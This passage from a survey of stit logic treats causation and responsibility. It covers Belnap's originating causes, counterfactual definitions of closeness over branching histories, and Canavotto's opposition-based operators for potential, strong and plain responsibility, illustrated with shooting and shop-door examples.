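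These conditions are not sufficient for causation. Suppose that a woman screams only when there is thunder, and that thunder also makes a man jump a moment later. Every path through the scream leads to a jump, even if the man cannot hear the scream. Von Wright dealt with such cases by appealing to agents, saying that one thing causes another if we could bring about the second by doing the first. If we made the woman scream when there was no thunder, the man would not jump. This gives the right answer, but it relies on the notion of bringing something about, which stit logic was supposed to explain.

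### Transitions, events and originating causes

Von Wright described changes as transitions from one state to another. Belnap (1999) agreed that we need transitions to understand agency, but argued that in an indeterministic world each transition must have a definite place among the possibilities. In *Causation in branching time (i)*, Xu (1997) built a theory of events and causes on the branching tree. Xu's *Combinations of Stit and Actions* restates the theory's basic definitions.

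A *past* $p$ is an initial stretch of a history, up to some point. An *outcome* $O$ is a part of the tree that lies at or after some moment and includes everything later than any of its members. A *transition* is a pair $\langle p, O\rangle$ in which all of $p$ comes before all of $O$. The transition occurs in the histories that enter $O$. An *event* is a non-empty set of transitions that occurs at most once in any history. The set may have many members because the same event can occur in different surroundings on different histories. The limit of one occurrence per history makes events particular, so three knocks on a door are three events unless we choose to treat them as one.

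Xu's main idea about causes is that one event follows another under a certain preconditioning circumstance. For example, we can change the shooting so that Beth freezes a moment before Alice decides whether to fire. Given that Beth has frozen, Dan's death follows the shot, but he survives on some histories in which Alice could shoot, because Beth might have been ready to knock her arm.

Stit logic also implies that Alice is to blame in this version. Once Beth has frozen, there is no open history in which she knocks Alice's arm, so Alice's choice guarantees the death. But if Alice commits herself first and Beth can still intervene, Beth sees to the death by standing still. A jury would be unlikely to swap their roles because of a half-second difference in timing.

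Xu treats an agent's actions as events made up of immediate transitions, which have no moment between the past and the outcome. If Alice performs action $e$ at $m$, the histories on which she does so form one of her choice cells at $m$. Unlike a choice cell, which belongs to a single moment, the action can also occur at other moments on other histories. Xu adds an operator $[\alpha, e]A$, read "by doing $e$, $\alpha$ sees to it that $A$", which holds exactly when $\alpha$ does $e$ and $\alpha$'s current choice guarantees $A$. Naming the action therefore adds nothing to what the choice guarantees. In the original case, where both women choose at once, Alice still does not see to it that Dan dies by shooting at him.

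Belnap starts from a particular outcome and looks for the points at which whether it would occur was still open. His account draws on J. L. Mackie's analysis of causes. In *Causes and Conditions*, Mackie (1965) argued that a cause is typically an *INUS condition*, meaning an insufficient but non-redundant part of an unnecessary but sufficient condition. He rejected the view that a cause is a preceding condition both necessary and sufficient for its effect.

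Alice's shot fits this description. It is sufficient for Dan's death only in combination with Beth's standing still, and neither can be left out, as with the NESS test. The combination is unnecessary if Dan could have died another way, such as by falling off a cliff. Beth's standing still is an INUS condition for the same reasons. Paul's pressing the button, however, is sufficient by itself, so it qualifies only if we add something else to the condition, such as intact wiring. The NESS test avoids this difficulty because it does not require a cause to be insufficient by itself.

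Belnap (2002), in *A theory of causation*, defines an *originating cause*, or *causa causans*, as a type of transition, and proves that the originating causes of an outcome have the structure of a set of INUS conditions. The proof uses the structure from Belnap's earlier *Branching Space-Time*, which combines indeterminism with relativity by ordering point events, each at one place and time. The stit tree instead orders moments that cover the whole world.

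This difference matters for the "insufficient part" in Mackie's definition. On an ordinary tree, the last transition before Dan's death became settled covers everything that Alice and Beth did at that moment, so it is sufficient by itself. But if Alice's hand and Beth's arm are at different places, their choices are separate transitions, and neither is sufficient without the other. An agent's choice is then an originating cause when it kept the outcome possible and an alternative choice would have ruled that outcome out. The woman's scream fails this test if the thunder had already settled that she would scream.

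The INUS theorem assumes that there is no "funny business", an assumption that resembles the independence of agents. Belnap (2002), in *EPR-like "funny business" in the theory of branching space-times*, considers chance events too far apart for light to travel between them. Funny business occurs when some combinations of their outcomes are impossible, even though each outcome is possible on its own. Belnap calls it "EPR-like" after a thought experiment about quantum mechanics by Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen.

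In Belnap's theory, an outcome always has a last point at which it is still open, the choice point, but no first point at which it is settled. Belnap found this puzzling and could not see what difference the alternative would make. *New Foundations for Branching Space-Times* (2021) offers a replacement for the principle that leads to this result.

Originating causes still do not distinguish Alice from Beth, and they do not determine what would have happened after a different choice. Oksanen (2002), in *Probabilistic causation in branching time*, combined Xu's ideas with counterfactuals and probabilities. But when agents act in sequence, an analysis must also specify how later agents would have responded.

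### What the next player would have done

Canavotto and Eric Pacuit call statements that depend on such responses *choice-driven counterfactuals*. They illustrate the idea with a betting game. David bets heads or tails, and another player, Max or Maxine, then flips one of two coins, one with heads on both sides and the other with tails on both sides. David wins if the coin matches his bet. Max can see the coins and always picks the one that makes David lose, while Maxine cannot see them and picks at random.

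Suppose David bets heads against Max and loses. Had he bet tails, he would still have lost, because Max would have switched coins. But the tree also has a history on which David bets tails and Max flips the tails coin, and nothing in the tree marks that choice as out of character for Max.

Canavotto and Pacuit therefore label some of the actions available at each moment as *deviant*, meaning they depart from what the agent does by default. A default may come from habit, preference, duty or a computer program. It is not a causal law, since someone who normally cheats at cards can also not cheat. For simplicity, they assume that an agent with any deviant options at a moment has exactly one option that is not deviant. An agent with no deviant options at a moment, such as Maxine, is *unconstrained*.

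We also need a clock to compare what happens at the same time on different histories. Let $t_m$ be the time of moment $m$. The counterfactual $\varphi \mathrel{\Box\!\!\rightarrow} \psi$, "if $\varphi$ were true, $\psi$ would be true", is true at $m/h$ if either no history makes $\varphi$ true at $t_m$, or some history that makes both $\varphi$ and $\psi$ true at $t_m$ is closer to $h$ than any history that makes $\varphi$ true and $\psi$ false at $t_m$. This is David Lewis's account of counterfactuals, with histories in place of possible worlds.

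Canavotto and Pacuit define "closer" in three ways. Each definition lists several comparisons in order of priority, and a later comparison matters only if all the earlier ones are tied. The first two are called *rewind* and *independence*, and we can call the third *influence*.

| Priority | Rewind | Independence | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | longer shared past with $h$ | longer shared past with $h$ | longer shared past with $h$ |
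| 2 | fewer agents act differently where the histories part | fewer agents act differently where the histories part | fewer agents act differently where the histories part |
| 3 | fewer deviant actions | more actions of unconstrained agents stay the same | more deviant actions that result from deviant actions on $h$ |
| 4 | | fewer deviant actions | fewer deviant actions |

The closeness of histories depends first on how much past they share, because counting deviant actions alone gives the wrong result. In the full version of the game, David first chooses whom to play against. Suppose he chooses Max, bets heads and loses. On some histories with no deviant actions, he chooses Maxine, bets tails and wins. If these were as close to the actual history as the one on which he bets tails against Max, it would be false that he would still have lost had he bet tails. They are further away because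 they branch off from the actual history earlier.

The number of agents who act differently matters when people choose at the same time. Suppose Max and Maxine both flip a coin after David bets, and David wins only if both coins match his bet. He bets heads, Max flips the tails coin as usual, and Maxine happens to flip the heads coin. If Max had flipped the heads coin, David would have won, provided Maxine's flip stayed the same. A history in which her flip also changes is further away, because two agents act differently in it. So for simultaneous choices, closeness gives the same comparison as the but-for test.

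The definitions disagree about later choices. Let David play against Maxine alone.

| | Maxine flips the heads coin | Maxine flips the tails coin |
|---|---|---|
| David bets heads | David wins | David loses (actual) |
| David bets tails | David loses | David wins |

The definitions disagree about whether David would have won if he had bet tails. Both histories in the bottom row diverge from the actual one at the bet, where only David acts differently, and neither includes a deviant action. The rewind definition therefore ranks them equally. It goes back to the bet, changes it and lets the coin be picked afresh, so David only *might* have won. The independence definition prefers the history on which Maxine still flips the tails coin, because she is unconstrained and her choice did not depend on David's, so David would have won. The influence definition agrees with the rewind definition here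 because nobody's action was deviant.

The influence definition can differ from both of the others when David plays against Max, who now has a fair coin too. Suppose David bets heads, Max flips the fair coin by mistake and it lands heads, so David wins. For the case where David bets tails instead, the rewind and independence definitions both favour the history without a deviant action, on which Max flips the heads coin and David loses. The influence definition uses a relation that holds between two deviant choices when one would lead to the other. If Max's mistake after the bet on heads would carry over to a bet on tails, the closest histories are those on which Max flips the fair coin or the tails coin, so David might have won.

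| If David had bet tails | Rewind | Independence | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| against Maxine, he would have won | false | true | false |
| against Max, who made a mistake, he would have lost | true | true | false |

Whether Max's mistake should carry over depends on why he made it. A momentary lapse would probably not recur, but if somebody had put the wrong labels on the coins, Max might well have flipped the fair one again. If he had stopped trying to beat David, he could have flipped any of the coins. The tree does not contain this information, so the modeller has to supply it.

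Canavotto and Pacuit connect this question to a dispute in game theory between Robert Aumann and Robert Stalnaker. Alice can end a game at once with 2 points for each player. If she continues, Bob can end it with 1 each or let Alice choose again, this time between 0 each and 3 each. Suppose she plans to stop at once, and to choose 3 each if she ever gets a second turn. Aumann holds that if she did continue, against her plan, and Bob gave her another turn, she would still choose 3 each. Stalnaker replies that someone who has already acted irrationally may do so again. In Canavotto and Pacuit's terms, Aumann and Stalnaker disagree about whether Alice's first deviation influences her later choice.

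The independence definition has its own problem, because it depends on how we label actions. In another example from Canavotto and Pacuit, Bob takes two of four fruits, leaving Ann to choose between an apple and a banana. She picks the banana. Had Bob chosen differently, he might have taken the banana. But the definition gives priority to histories on which Ann performs the same type of action, so it implies that she would still have picked the banana. Canavotto and Pacuit suggest that choosing a banana over an apple is a different type of action from choosing a banana over a grapefruit. This solves the problem here, but they leave open whether it does in general.

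### Changing a history and changing an equation

A causal model can represent the same game. Let $B$ be 1 if David bets heads and 0 if he bets tails, and let $C$ be 1 if the coin shows heads and 0 if it shows tails. Max's default becomes the equation $C := 1 - B$. Maxine's choice doesn't depend on anything in the game, so her equation is $C := U_C$, where $U_C$ is exogenous. Suppose that David bet heads and the coin showed tails. If we then set $B$ to 0, $C$ changes to 1 in Max's game and David still loses, whereas in Maxine's game $U_C$ stays at 0 and David wins.

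Intervention therefore gives the same result as independence in Maxine's case. Both hold fixed whatever does not depend on the changed choice, even if it happens later. Rewind holds the past fixed but reopens later choices that no default determines.

Max's mistake is harder to model, since the equation $C := 1 - B$ doesn't allow for it. The modeller could add an exogenous variable for whether Max slips and another for how the fair coin lands. Setting $B$ to 0 changes neither, so Max still slips, the coin still lands heads and David loses. Under Rewind, David also loses, but because Max would have flipped the heads coin. The modeller would need a different equation to make the mistake depend on the bet.

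Lorini (2026), in *A Rule-based Modal Framework for Causal Reasoning*, combines similarity and intervention. A state is a pair $(C, V)$, where $C$ is a set of causal rules and $V$ records which facts are true. $V$ must satisfy the rules in $C$. Lorini's example has three rules: it is hot if and only if it is a dry midsummer day, a person drinks a lot if and only if it is hot, and the person sweats a lot if and only if it is hot.

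Suppose it is a cool day, and the person neither drinks a lot nor sweats. Would the person have sweated if they had drunk a lot? If we keep all the rules and change only facts, it must have been hot, and the person would have sweated. Philosophers call this *backtracking*, because it revises the causes of the supposed event. An intervention instead replaces the rule for drinking and leaves the weather unchanged, so the person does not sweat. The answer depends on whether we hold the rules or the earlier facts fixed.

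*A Non-Interventionist Approach to Causal Reasoning based on Lewisian Counterfactuals* (Aguilera-Ventura, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares states by both rules and facts. One state is at least as close to the actual state as another if it keeps every actual rule that the other keeps and changes no fact that the other leaves unchanged. If one state keeps a rule that the other drops but changes a fact that the other leaves unchanged, neither is closer. Aguilera-Ventura and colleagues interpret Lewis's "small miracles", the departures from law that counterfactuals require, as minimal changes to the set of rules.

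With this measure they define actual causes without mentioning interventions. Their theorem covers models without feedback in which every variable is either true or false. A conjunction of facts $\lambda$ is an actual cause of $\omega$, in the sense of Halpern's modified definition, exactly when:

- $\lambda$ is true;
- if every fact in $\lambda$ were reversed and the exogenous variables kept their actual values, $\omega$ *might* be false;
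- for any setting of only some of the variables in $\lambda$, with the same exogenous values, $\omega$ *would* still be true.

Keeping the exogenous values fixed blocks backtracking. The definition can do without Halpern's clause about freezing other variables because it also considers states in which a rule fails. An example is the bomb on which Paul's button cuts the wire from Ruth's. Both people press, no current arrives from Ruth's button, and the bomb explodes. In one closest state where Paul does not press, the wiring works as usual, current arrives from Ruth's button and the bomb explodes. In another, the rule for the wire fails, no current arrives and the bomb does not explode. More rules hold in the first state, but only the second preserves the fact that no current arrived, so neither is closer. The bomb therefore *might* not have exploded if Paul had not pressed, and his pressing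 is a cause. The state with the broken rule has the same facts as Halpern's model with the current frozen at its actual value.

A drawback of this approach is that some counterfactuals hold only with "might" rather than "would". Aguilera-Ventura and colleagues describe a videogame in which key 3 makes a character jump. If the player pressed key 3, the character only *might* jump, since the rule for the key might fail instead. To conclude that the character *would* jump, we must also suppose that the rule still holds. Similarly, if Alice had not shot, we can conclude only that Dan might have lived. Intervention implies that he would have lived, because it leaves the equation for his death unchanged.

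The approaches also differ in which general principles of reasoning hold. The table compares rewind and independence on the tree, the measure of Aguilera-Ventura and colleagues, and intervention in a causal model without feedback.

| Principle | Rewind and independence | Shared rules and facts | Intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| If $\varphi$ and $\psi$ are both true, then $\psi$ would be true if $\varphi$ were. | holds | can fail when $\psi$ is about the causal rules | holds |
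| If $\varphi$ were true, either $\psi$ would be true or $\psi$ would be false. | fails | fails | holds |
| If $\chi$ would be true given $\varphi$, and $\psi$ might be, then $\chi$ would be true given $\varphi$ and $\psi$ together. | holds | fails | holds |

Lorini proves that in rule-based models without feedback, an intervention has exactly one possible result once the exogenous values are fixed. "Might" and "would" therefore coincide, which explains the intervention column. The last principle in the table fails for Aguilera-Ventura and colleagues because some states are not comparable. A weaker version holds, which allows one to add to the supposition any basic fact that is actually true or any actual rule. The language of interventions is more limited, since each supposition must set particular variables to particular values. One cannot suppose that David bet tails or refused to play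 without specifying which.

The rewind and independence definitions make "at the next moment, $\psi$ would be true if $\varphi$ were" equivalent to "if $\varphi$ were true at the next moment, $\psi$ would be true then". Richmond Thomason and Anil Gupta rejected this equivalence. In their view, it can be true before Max flips the coin that David would lose if he bet tails, but false afterwards that he would have lost if he had bet tails. They hold fixed as much as possible of the past up to the time of speaking, which after the flip includes the flip itself. Canavotto and Pacuit hold the past fixed only up to the bet, and find it natural to tell David after the game that he would have lost either way.

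On the rewind definition, if $\varphi$ is now settled to be false, and $\psi$ would be settled if $\varphi$ were true, then the counterfactual "if $\varphi$ were true, $\psi$ would be true" is settled now. This principle can fail on the independence definition, because the closest alternative may depend on what an unconstrained agent is now choosing.

These differences affect what counts as a cause. David bet heads and lost to Maxine. Under the independence definition, his bet was a but-for cause of the loss, since he would have won by betting tails. Under the rewind definition it was not, because he might have lost even if he had bet tails.

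## Adding action types and interference to stit logic

The definitions so far don't distinguish between Alice and Beth when Alice shoots and Beth stands still at the same moment. In *Causal Agency and Responsibility*, Baltag, Canavotto and Smets (2021) argue that stit logic needs a causal relation between actions, and they add one. In their terms, one action *opposes* another if doing the first interferes with doing the second. Beth's knocking Alice's arm opposes Alice's shooting, but nothing Alice can do opposes Beth's standing still. The definitions below follow the version of the logic in Canavotto's thesis.

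The logic follows the reasoning of a jury, which first works out who was involved and what they were doing. The jury then asks whose actions could be expected to lead to the outcome, and which of those actually contributed to it.

### Naming actions

In standard stit logic, a choice is just a set of histories at one moment, so no formula can identify Alice's action as a shooting. Action types, which can recur at many moments, make this possible. John Horty and Eric Pacuit had already added them to stit logic for a different purpose, to describe what agents know they can do. According to *Neighbourhood semantics and axioms for strategic fragment of classical stit logic* (2022), they held that an agent with this kind of ability must know that a certain type of action guarantees the result.

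Baltag and colleagues tie each action type to the agent who performs it. If $a$ is shooting and $i$ is Alice, then $a_i$ is shooting by Alice, which is a different type from shooting by Dan. The modeller decides how specific the types are, so "Alice's shooting Dan with a rifle while stepping back" can also be a type.

A *group action* $\alpha_I$ assigns one action type to each member of the group $I$. For example, Alice shooting while Beth stands still is a group action, even though they have no common plan. A group action is *complete* if it assigns an action type to every agent. We say that $\alpha_I$ is part of $\beta_J$, written $\alpha_I \sqsubseteq \beta_J$, if everyone in $I$ is also in $J$ and has the same action type in both.

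Each pair $m/h$ is now labeled with the complete group action that the agents perform there. The formula $\mathsf{do}(\alpha_I)$ is true at $m/h$ if $\alpha_I$ is part of that label. The histories through $m$ on which an agent performs the same type of action form one of the agent's choice cells, so the new models are the old ones with action types naming the cells. Agents are still independent, so Alice's shot still cannot guarantee a death that Beth could prevent.

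Time moves in steps, and each action takes one step. $\mathsf{X}\varphi$ means that $\varphi$ is true at the next moment of the history. With an action in the brackets instead of a group,

$$[\alpha_I]\varphi \ := \ \Box(\mathsf{do}(\alpha_I) \rightarrow \mathsf{X}\varphi)$$

means that doing $\alpha_I$ now ensures $\varphi$ next. To do something, in this logic, is to be in the process of doing it, and the process can fail. Alice may be closing a door that stays open.

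### Opposition and expected results

The formula $\beta_J \triangleright \alpha_I$ means that $\beta_J$ opposes $\alpha_I$. The modeller lists which actions oppose which, subject to two conditions:

- *Irreflexivity*: no action opposes itself.
- *Monotonicity*: if $\beta_J \triangleright \alpha_I$ and $\alpha_I \sqsubseteq \gamma_K$, then $\beta_J \triangleright \gamma_K$. Whatever opposes part of a group action opposes the whole.

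For example, if Ilaria comes down a narrow staircase while Aybüke is going up, Ilaria interferes with Aybüke. By monotonicity, Ilaria also interferes with the group action in which Aybüke goes up and Tom rings the doorbell. Interfering with an action need not stop it, since Ilaria may walk back up to let Aybüke pass.

The two conditions together imply that no action opposes a part of itself, because it would then oppose itself. But one part of a group action can oppose another, as Beth's knock opposes Alice's shot.

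Monotonicity applies only to the opposed action. Alice's shooting Dan opposes Dan's skipping rope, but Alice's shooting him while Beth knocks her arm need not, because the knock cancels the interference. Opposition need not be mutual, since Dan's skipping does not interfere with Alice's shooting. For simplicity, the relation ignores circumstances, so Alice's shooting opposes Dan's skipping even when there is a wall between them.

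An action is *unopposed* if the agents perform it and nothing else they do opposes it:

$$\overline{\mathsf{do}}(\alpha_I) \ := \ \mathsf{do}(\alpha_I) \wedge \bigwedge_{\beta_J}\big(\mathsf{do}(\beta_J) \rightarrow \neg(\beta_J \triangleright \alpha_I)\big)$$

An outcome is an *expected result* of an action if it follows whenever the action is unopposed:

$$\mathsf{exp}(\alpha_I, \varphi) \ := \ \Box(\overline{\mathsf{do}}(\alpha_I) \rightarrow \mathsf{X}\varphi)$$

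In the table for the shooting, Alice's choices are the rows and Beth's are the columns. For deliberative stit, we check every square in the row where Alice shoots, whereas for the expected-result test we skip the squares where something opposes her shot. That rules out the square where Beth knocks her arm and leaves only the one where Dan dies, so his death is an expected result of the shot. Nothing opposes Beth's standing still, so we check that whole column, which includes a square where Alice holds fire and Dan lives. His death is therefore not an expected result of Beth's standing still.

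Canavotto compares removing interference in this way to intervening on a causal model. The two are only partly alike. An intervention on a model without feedback has only one result in a given context, whereas an action's expected result must follow on every history where the action is unopposed, whatever else the other agents do.

### Three kinds of responsibility

Some expected results come about for other reasons, so the logic also needs tests for actual causes. Canavotto uses the but-for and NESS tests, now written with names for actions. The but-for test is

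$$\mathsf{but}(\alpha_I,\varphi) \ := \ \mathsf{X}\varphi \wedge \bigvee_{\gamma \sqsupseteq \alpha_I}\Big(\mathsf{do}(\gamma) \wedge \bigwedge_{\beta\,:\,\beta_I \neq \alpha_I} [\gamma_{-I}\beta_I]\neg\varphi\Big).$$

Here $\gamma$ is what all the agents actually do, and $\gamma_{-I}\beta_I$ is the same complete action with $I$'s part replaced by $\beta_I$. So $\varphi$ comes about, but would not have if $I$ had acted in any other way while everyone else acted as they did.

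The NESS test is

$$\mathsf{ness}(\alpha_I,\varphi) \ := \ \bigvee_{\beta_J \sqsupseteq \alpha_I}\Big(\mathsf{do}(\beta_J) \wedge [\beta_J]\varphi \wedge \bigwedge_{K \subsetneq J}\neg[\beta_K]\varphi\Big).$$

In words, $\alpha_I$ is part of a group action that the agents actually perform and that ensures $\varphi$, and no smaller part of that group action ensures $\varphi$. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) adapts the NESS test to games with chance moves and mixed strategies.

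Canavotto combines these ingredients into operators for *potential*, *strong* and *plain* responsibility, in that order:

$$[I\ \mathsf{pres}]\varphi := \bigvee_{\alpha}\big(\mathsf{do}(\alpha_I) \wedge \mathsf{exp}(\alpha_I,\varphi)\big) \wedge \mathsf{X}\varphi \wedge \neg\Box\mathsf{X}\varphi$$

$$[I\ \mathsf{sres}]\varphi := \bigvee_{\alpha}\big(\mathsf{do}(\alpha_I) \wedge \mathsf{exp}(\alpha_I,\varphi) \wedge \mathsf{but}(\alpha_I,\varphi) \wedge \neg\Box\mathsf{do}(\alpha_I)\big) \wedge \neg\Box\mathsf{X}\varphi$$

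$$[I\ \mathsf{res}]\varphi := \bigvee_{\alpha}\big(\mathsf{do}(\alpha_I) \wedge \mathsf{exp}(\alpha_I,\varphi) \wedge \mathsf{ness}(\alpha_I,\varphi) \wedge \neg\Box\mathsf{do}(\alpha_I)\big) \wedge \neg\Box\mathsf{X}\varphi$$

The disjunction over $\alpha$ only picks out what $I$ actually does. The clause $\mathsf{exp}(\alpha_I,\varphi)$ excludes people whose actions contributed only by accident. Canavotto likens it to the rule in criminal law that a defendant's act must have played a substantial part in the harm, beyond being a factual cause of it. Potential responsibility needs a separate clause, $\mathsf{X}\varphi$, to ensure that the outcome comes about, while the but-for and NESS tests already imply this for the other two kinds of responsibility.

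The clause $\neg\Box\mathsf{X}\varphi$ comes from deliberative stit. It requires that the outcome was not already settled, since nobody is responsible for an outcome that would have happened whatever they did.

The clause $\neg\Box\mathsf{do}(\alpha_I)$ requires that $I$ could have done something else. Canavotto includes it because we do not hold people responsible for what they were forced to do. The but-for test also needs the clause because, if $I$ has only one available action, no history contains an alternative, and every claim about what the alternatives would have led to is trivially true. Without the clause, an agent with no alternatives, such as a prisoner chained to a wall, would count as a but-for cause of everything that happened next.

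Alice is potentially, strongly and plainly responsible for Dan's death, because her shot kills him unless someone interferes, and he would have lived if she had not fired. Beth is not responsible in any of these senses, because Dan's death is not an expected result of her standing still.

As with deliberative stit, these verdicts depend on timing. If Alice is already committed to shooting when Beth chooses, Beth becomes strongly and plainly responsible, and Alice, who has no alternative left, is only potentially responsible. Canavotto replies that we need to know how Alice came to have no alternative, which would require extending the definitions to actions over several steps.

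Potential responsibility is meant to cover people such as Carl in another of Canavotto's examples. Carl and Alice both fire at Dan, but someone runs in front of Carl's bullet, and Alice's kills Dan. Carl is only potentially responsible for the death, and Canavotto notes that a court could convict him of attempted murder at most. But potential responsibility differs from attempt, because if Alice had missed, Dan would have lived and Carl would not have been even potentially responsible for his death, although he had made the same attempt.

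Strong responsibility, unlike plain responsibility, implies that $I$ could have prevented the outcome, given what everyone else did. Despite the names, strong responsibility does not imply plain responsibility. Suppose Carl tries to enter Alice's shop while she is closing the door, a gust of wind happens to hold the door open, and he gets in. If he had gone home, he would not be inside, so he is strongly responsible for being there. But nobody's actions guaranteed that he would get in, so there is no NESS cause and no plain responsibility. An individual's strong responsibility does imply plain responsibility when the agents' choices together guarantee the outcome.

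### The shop door

In Canavotto's main example, a person takes the place of the wind. Alice is closing her shop, but Beth does not want to leave and grabs her. At the same time, Carl tries to enter instead of going home. Because Beth is holding Alice, the door stays open and Carl gets in. The table shows where Carl ends up for each combination of choices.

| | Carl tries to enter | Carl goes home |
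|---|---|---|
| Alice closes, Beth holds her | inside (actual) | outside |
| Alice closes, Beth leaves | outside | outside |
| Alice leaves the door open, Beth holds her | inside | outside |
| Alice leaves the door open, Beth leaves | inside | outside |

Beth's holding Alice opposes Alice's closing the shop, and Alice's closing the shop opposes Carl's entering. The only other oppositions are those that follow by monotonicity for group actions that include Alice's closing or Carl's entering.

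Carl's attempt to enter is unopposed only when Alice leaves the door open. He gets in on both histories where she does, so his being inside is an expected result of his attempt. Alice's closing is unopposed only when Beth leaves, and then Carl stays outside whatever he does, so the expected result of Alice's closing is the opposite of what happened. Nothing opposes Beth's holding Alice, so we consider all four histories where she does so. Carl is inside on two of them and outside on the other two, so neither is an expected result of what Beth does.

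To apply the but-for test, we start from the actual square and change one person's action. If Alice had left the door open, Carl would still have got in, so her closing the shop is not a but-for cause. If Beth had left, the door would have shut Carl out, and if Carl had gone home, he would not be inside. So Beth's action and Carl's are both but-for causes.

The NESS test gives the same answer. If Beth holds Alice and Carl tries to enter, Carl gets in whatever Alice does. Neither action is enough alone, and together they form the only minimal sufficient group action that the agents actually perform.

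| | Expected to get Carl inside | But-for cause | NESS cause | Sees to it (dstit) | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | no | no | no | no | none |
| Beth | no | yes | yes | no | none |
| Carl | yes | yes | yes | no | strong and plain |
| Beth and Carl together | yes | yes | yes | yes | strong and plain |

In deliberative stit, only the pair is responsible for Carl's getting in, while under the new operators Carl is also individually responsible. The verdict on Beth is less convincing, because she is cleared of individual responsibility for the same reason as the Beth who stood still during the shooting, even though this time she physically restrained someone. If Carl were a thief and Beth his accomplice, the definitions would still not make her individually responsible for his getting in.

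Canavotto then adds a fourth person, Diana, who pushes Carl into the shop instead of going home. She is strong enough that she would have succeeded even if Beth had not held Alice. Now nobody passes the but-for test. Carl would have got in without Diana's push because Beth was holding Alice, and Diana's push would have got him in whatever the others did.

Under the NESS test, there are two minimal sufficient conditions: Diana's push, and Beth's and Carl's actions together. Beth, Carl and Diana are therefore all NESS causes, and Alice is not. Carl's being inside is an expected result of Carl's action and of Diana's, but still not of Beth's. So Carl and Diana are each plainly responsible and Beth is not, although she and Carl are plainly responsible as a pair. Nobody is strongly responsible, alone or in a group.

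Carl is plainly responsible for being inside, even though he could not have stayed out with Diana pushing him. If he had tried to go home, he would still have ended up inside, but he would not have been responsible, because Diana's push would have been the only minimal sufficient condition for his being there.

Diana's arrival also affects Alice, because Diana may push Carl through the door even when Beth leaves and nothing opposes Alice's closing the shop. Keeping Carl out is therefore no longer an expected result of closing the shop, unless the modeller adds that Diana's push opposes Alice's closing.

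### Where the new operators agree with deliberative stit

Anyone who sees to an outcome is also potentially responsible for it. If Diana's push gets Carl inside on every history where she pushes, it does so on those where her push is unopposed. The converse holds when nothing can oppose what the agent does, because the expected-result test then covers the agent's whole choice cell. More precisely, if $\alpha_I$ is what $I$ actually does,

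$$[I\ \mathsf{pres}]\varphi \wedge \Box\big(\mathsf{do}(\alpha_I) \rightarrow \overline{\mathsf{do}}(\alpha_I)\big) \ \rightarrow \ [I\ \mathsf{dstit}]\mathsf{X}\varphi .$$

An individual who sees to an outcome also has plain responsibility for it. Such an agent passes the NESS test, as shown earlier, and must have had an alternative, since otherwise the outcome would have been settled. So when nothing can oppose an individual's action, potential responsibility, plain responsibility and deliberative stit coincide. On this account, standard stit logic describes the special case in which agents do not interfere with one another.

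Even then, strong responsibility is different. Paul and Ruth both see to the explosion and are plainly responsible for it, but neither is strongly responsible, because neither press is a but-for cause.

Groups can also differ in responsibility when no one opposes them. Paul and Ruth together see to the explosion, but the pair is only potentially responsible, because their joint action is neither necessary nor minimally sufficient. If both buttons must be pressed to set off the bomb, the pair is strongly and plainly responsible, and neither member is responsible alone. Canavotto concludes that a group is responsible in this framework only when no member stands out as a substantial contributor.

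This is not true in general. In the first shop case, Beth and Carl are strongly and plainly responsible as a pair, and so is Carl alone. The same goes for the shooting. Together, Alice's shot and Beth's standing still are a but-for cause and a minimal sufficient condition of Dan's death, which is also their expected result. So Beth belongs to a responsible pair, though she is not responsible as an individual. Getting the result Canavotto describes would require an added clause that excludes groups with a responsible member.

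### Who decides what opposes what

If the modeller did not list Beth's knock as opposing Alice's shot, Dan's death would not be an expected result of the shot, and Alice would not be responsible. The modeller could also make Beth responsible by adding that Alice's holding fire opposes Beth's standing still. This entry is absurd, but it violates neither irreflexivity nor monotonicity. Beth's standing still would then be unopposed only when Alice shoots, so Dan's death would be its expected result, and Beth would be both strongly and plainly responsible.

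Canavotto expects modellers to rely on their common-sense understanding of the world and of the words that describe the actions. They may still disagree, but so may people who build causal models, since they have to choose the variables and equations. Canavotto sees this as an advantage, because it separates telling a causal story from justifying it. The thesis quotes Halpern's similar defence of causal models, which also appears in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014). Halpern and Pearl describe the choice of model as ultimately subjective.

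This reply works well for action types. Describing what someone did as "shooting at Dan's legs" rather than "shooting at Dan" is much like choosing a variable, and can change the expected result in the same way. Modellers can abuse this freedom in either framework, as *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation* (2014) acknowledges for causal models.

The reply is weaker for opposition, because equations are not a matter of choice in the same sense. In *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, Halpern and Hitchcock (2011) hold that the choice of variables is subjective, but that the world then determines which equations are correct. We can in principle check the equations by intervening. Similarly, according to *Graded Causation and Defaults* (2013), the equations should be clear if the variables are well chosen and we understand how the system behaves.

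Even if we could rerun the shooting and make Alice and Beth act differently, we could not use the results to check the list of oppositions. The two models, with and without the absurd entry, contain the same actions and assign the same outcome to every combination of them, so the results would fit both equally well.

Opposition is more like another ingredient of some causal models, information about what is normal. Halpern and Hitchcock discuss pairs of cases that have equations of the same form but seem to call for different verdicts. They conclude that a definition of actual cause must use more than equations, and add defaults about what typically happens or what people ought to do. They admit that this makes a model harder to justify.

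In the shooting example, Dan dies if and only if Alice shoots and Beth stands still. The table of outcomes stays the same if we swap the two women's roles, so that standing still takes the place of shooting and knocking Alice's arm takes the place of holding fire. A rule based only on who could have changed the outcome must therefore treat Alice and Beth alike. Baltag and colleagues are right that stit logic needs a further ingredient to distinguish them, but their comparison with structural equations does not show that any particular list of oppositions is correct.

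Looking at more than Dan's death could give us some evidence about the list. Beth's knock changes where the gun points, so it alters the course of Alice's action. Alice's holding fire doesn't change how Beth is standing. A modeller who included the direction of the gun and Beth's posture could check both facts. Canavotto suggests a different analysis, on which one action opposes another if their goals conflict, or if achieving the first goal makes the second less likely. Goals might also help with side effects. Under the present definitions, if the noise of the shot is enough to make Beth faint, Alice is responsible for her fainting, a result Canavotto finds counterintuitive.

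Even a sensible list can produce a bad verdict, because every outcome counts as an expected result of an action that cannot be performed unopposed. Suppose that, during the shooting, a man in the crowd is jostling Beth and cannot help it. His jostling opposes her standing still, so there is no history on which she stands still unopposed. Dan's death is then trivially an expected result of her standing still. Since she could have knocked Alice's arm, the jostling is enough to make her count as both strongly and plainly responsible for his death.

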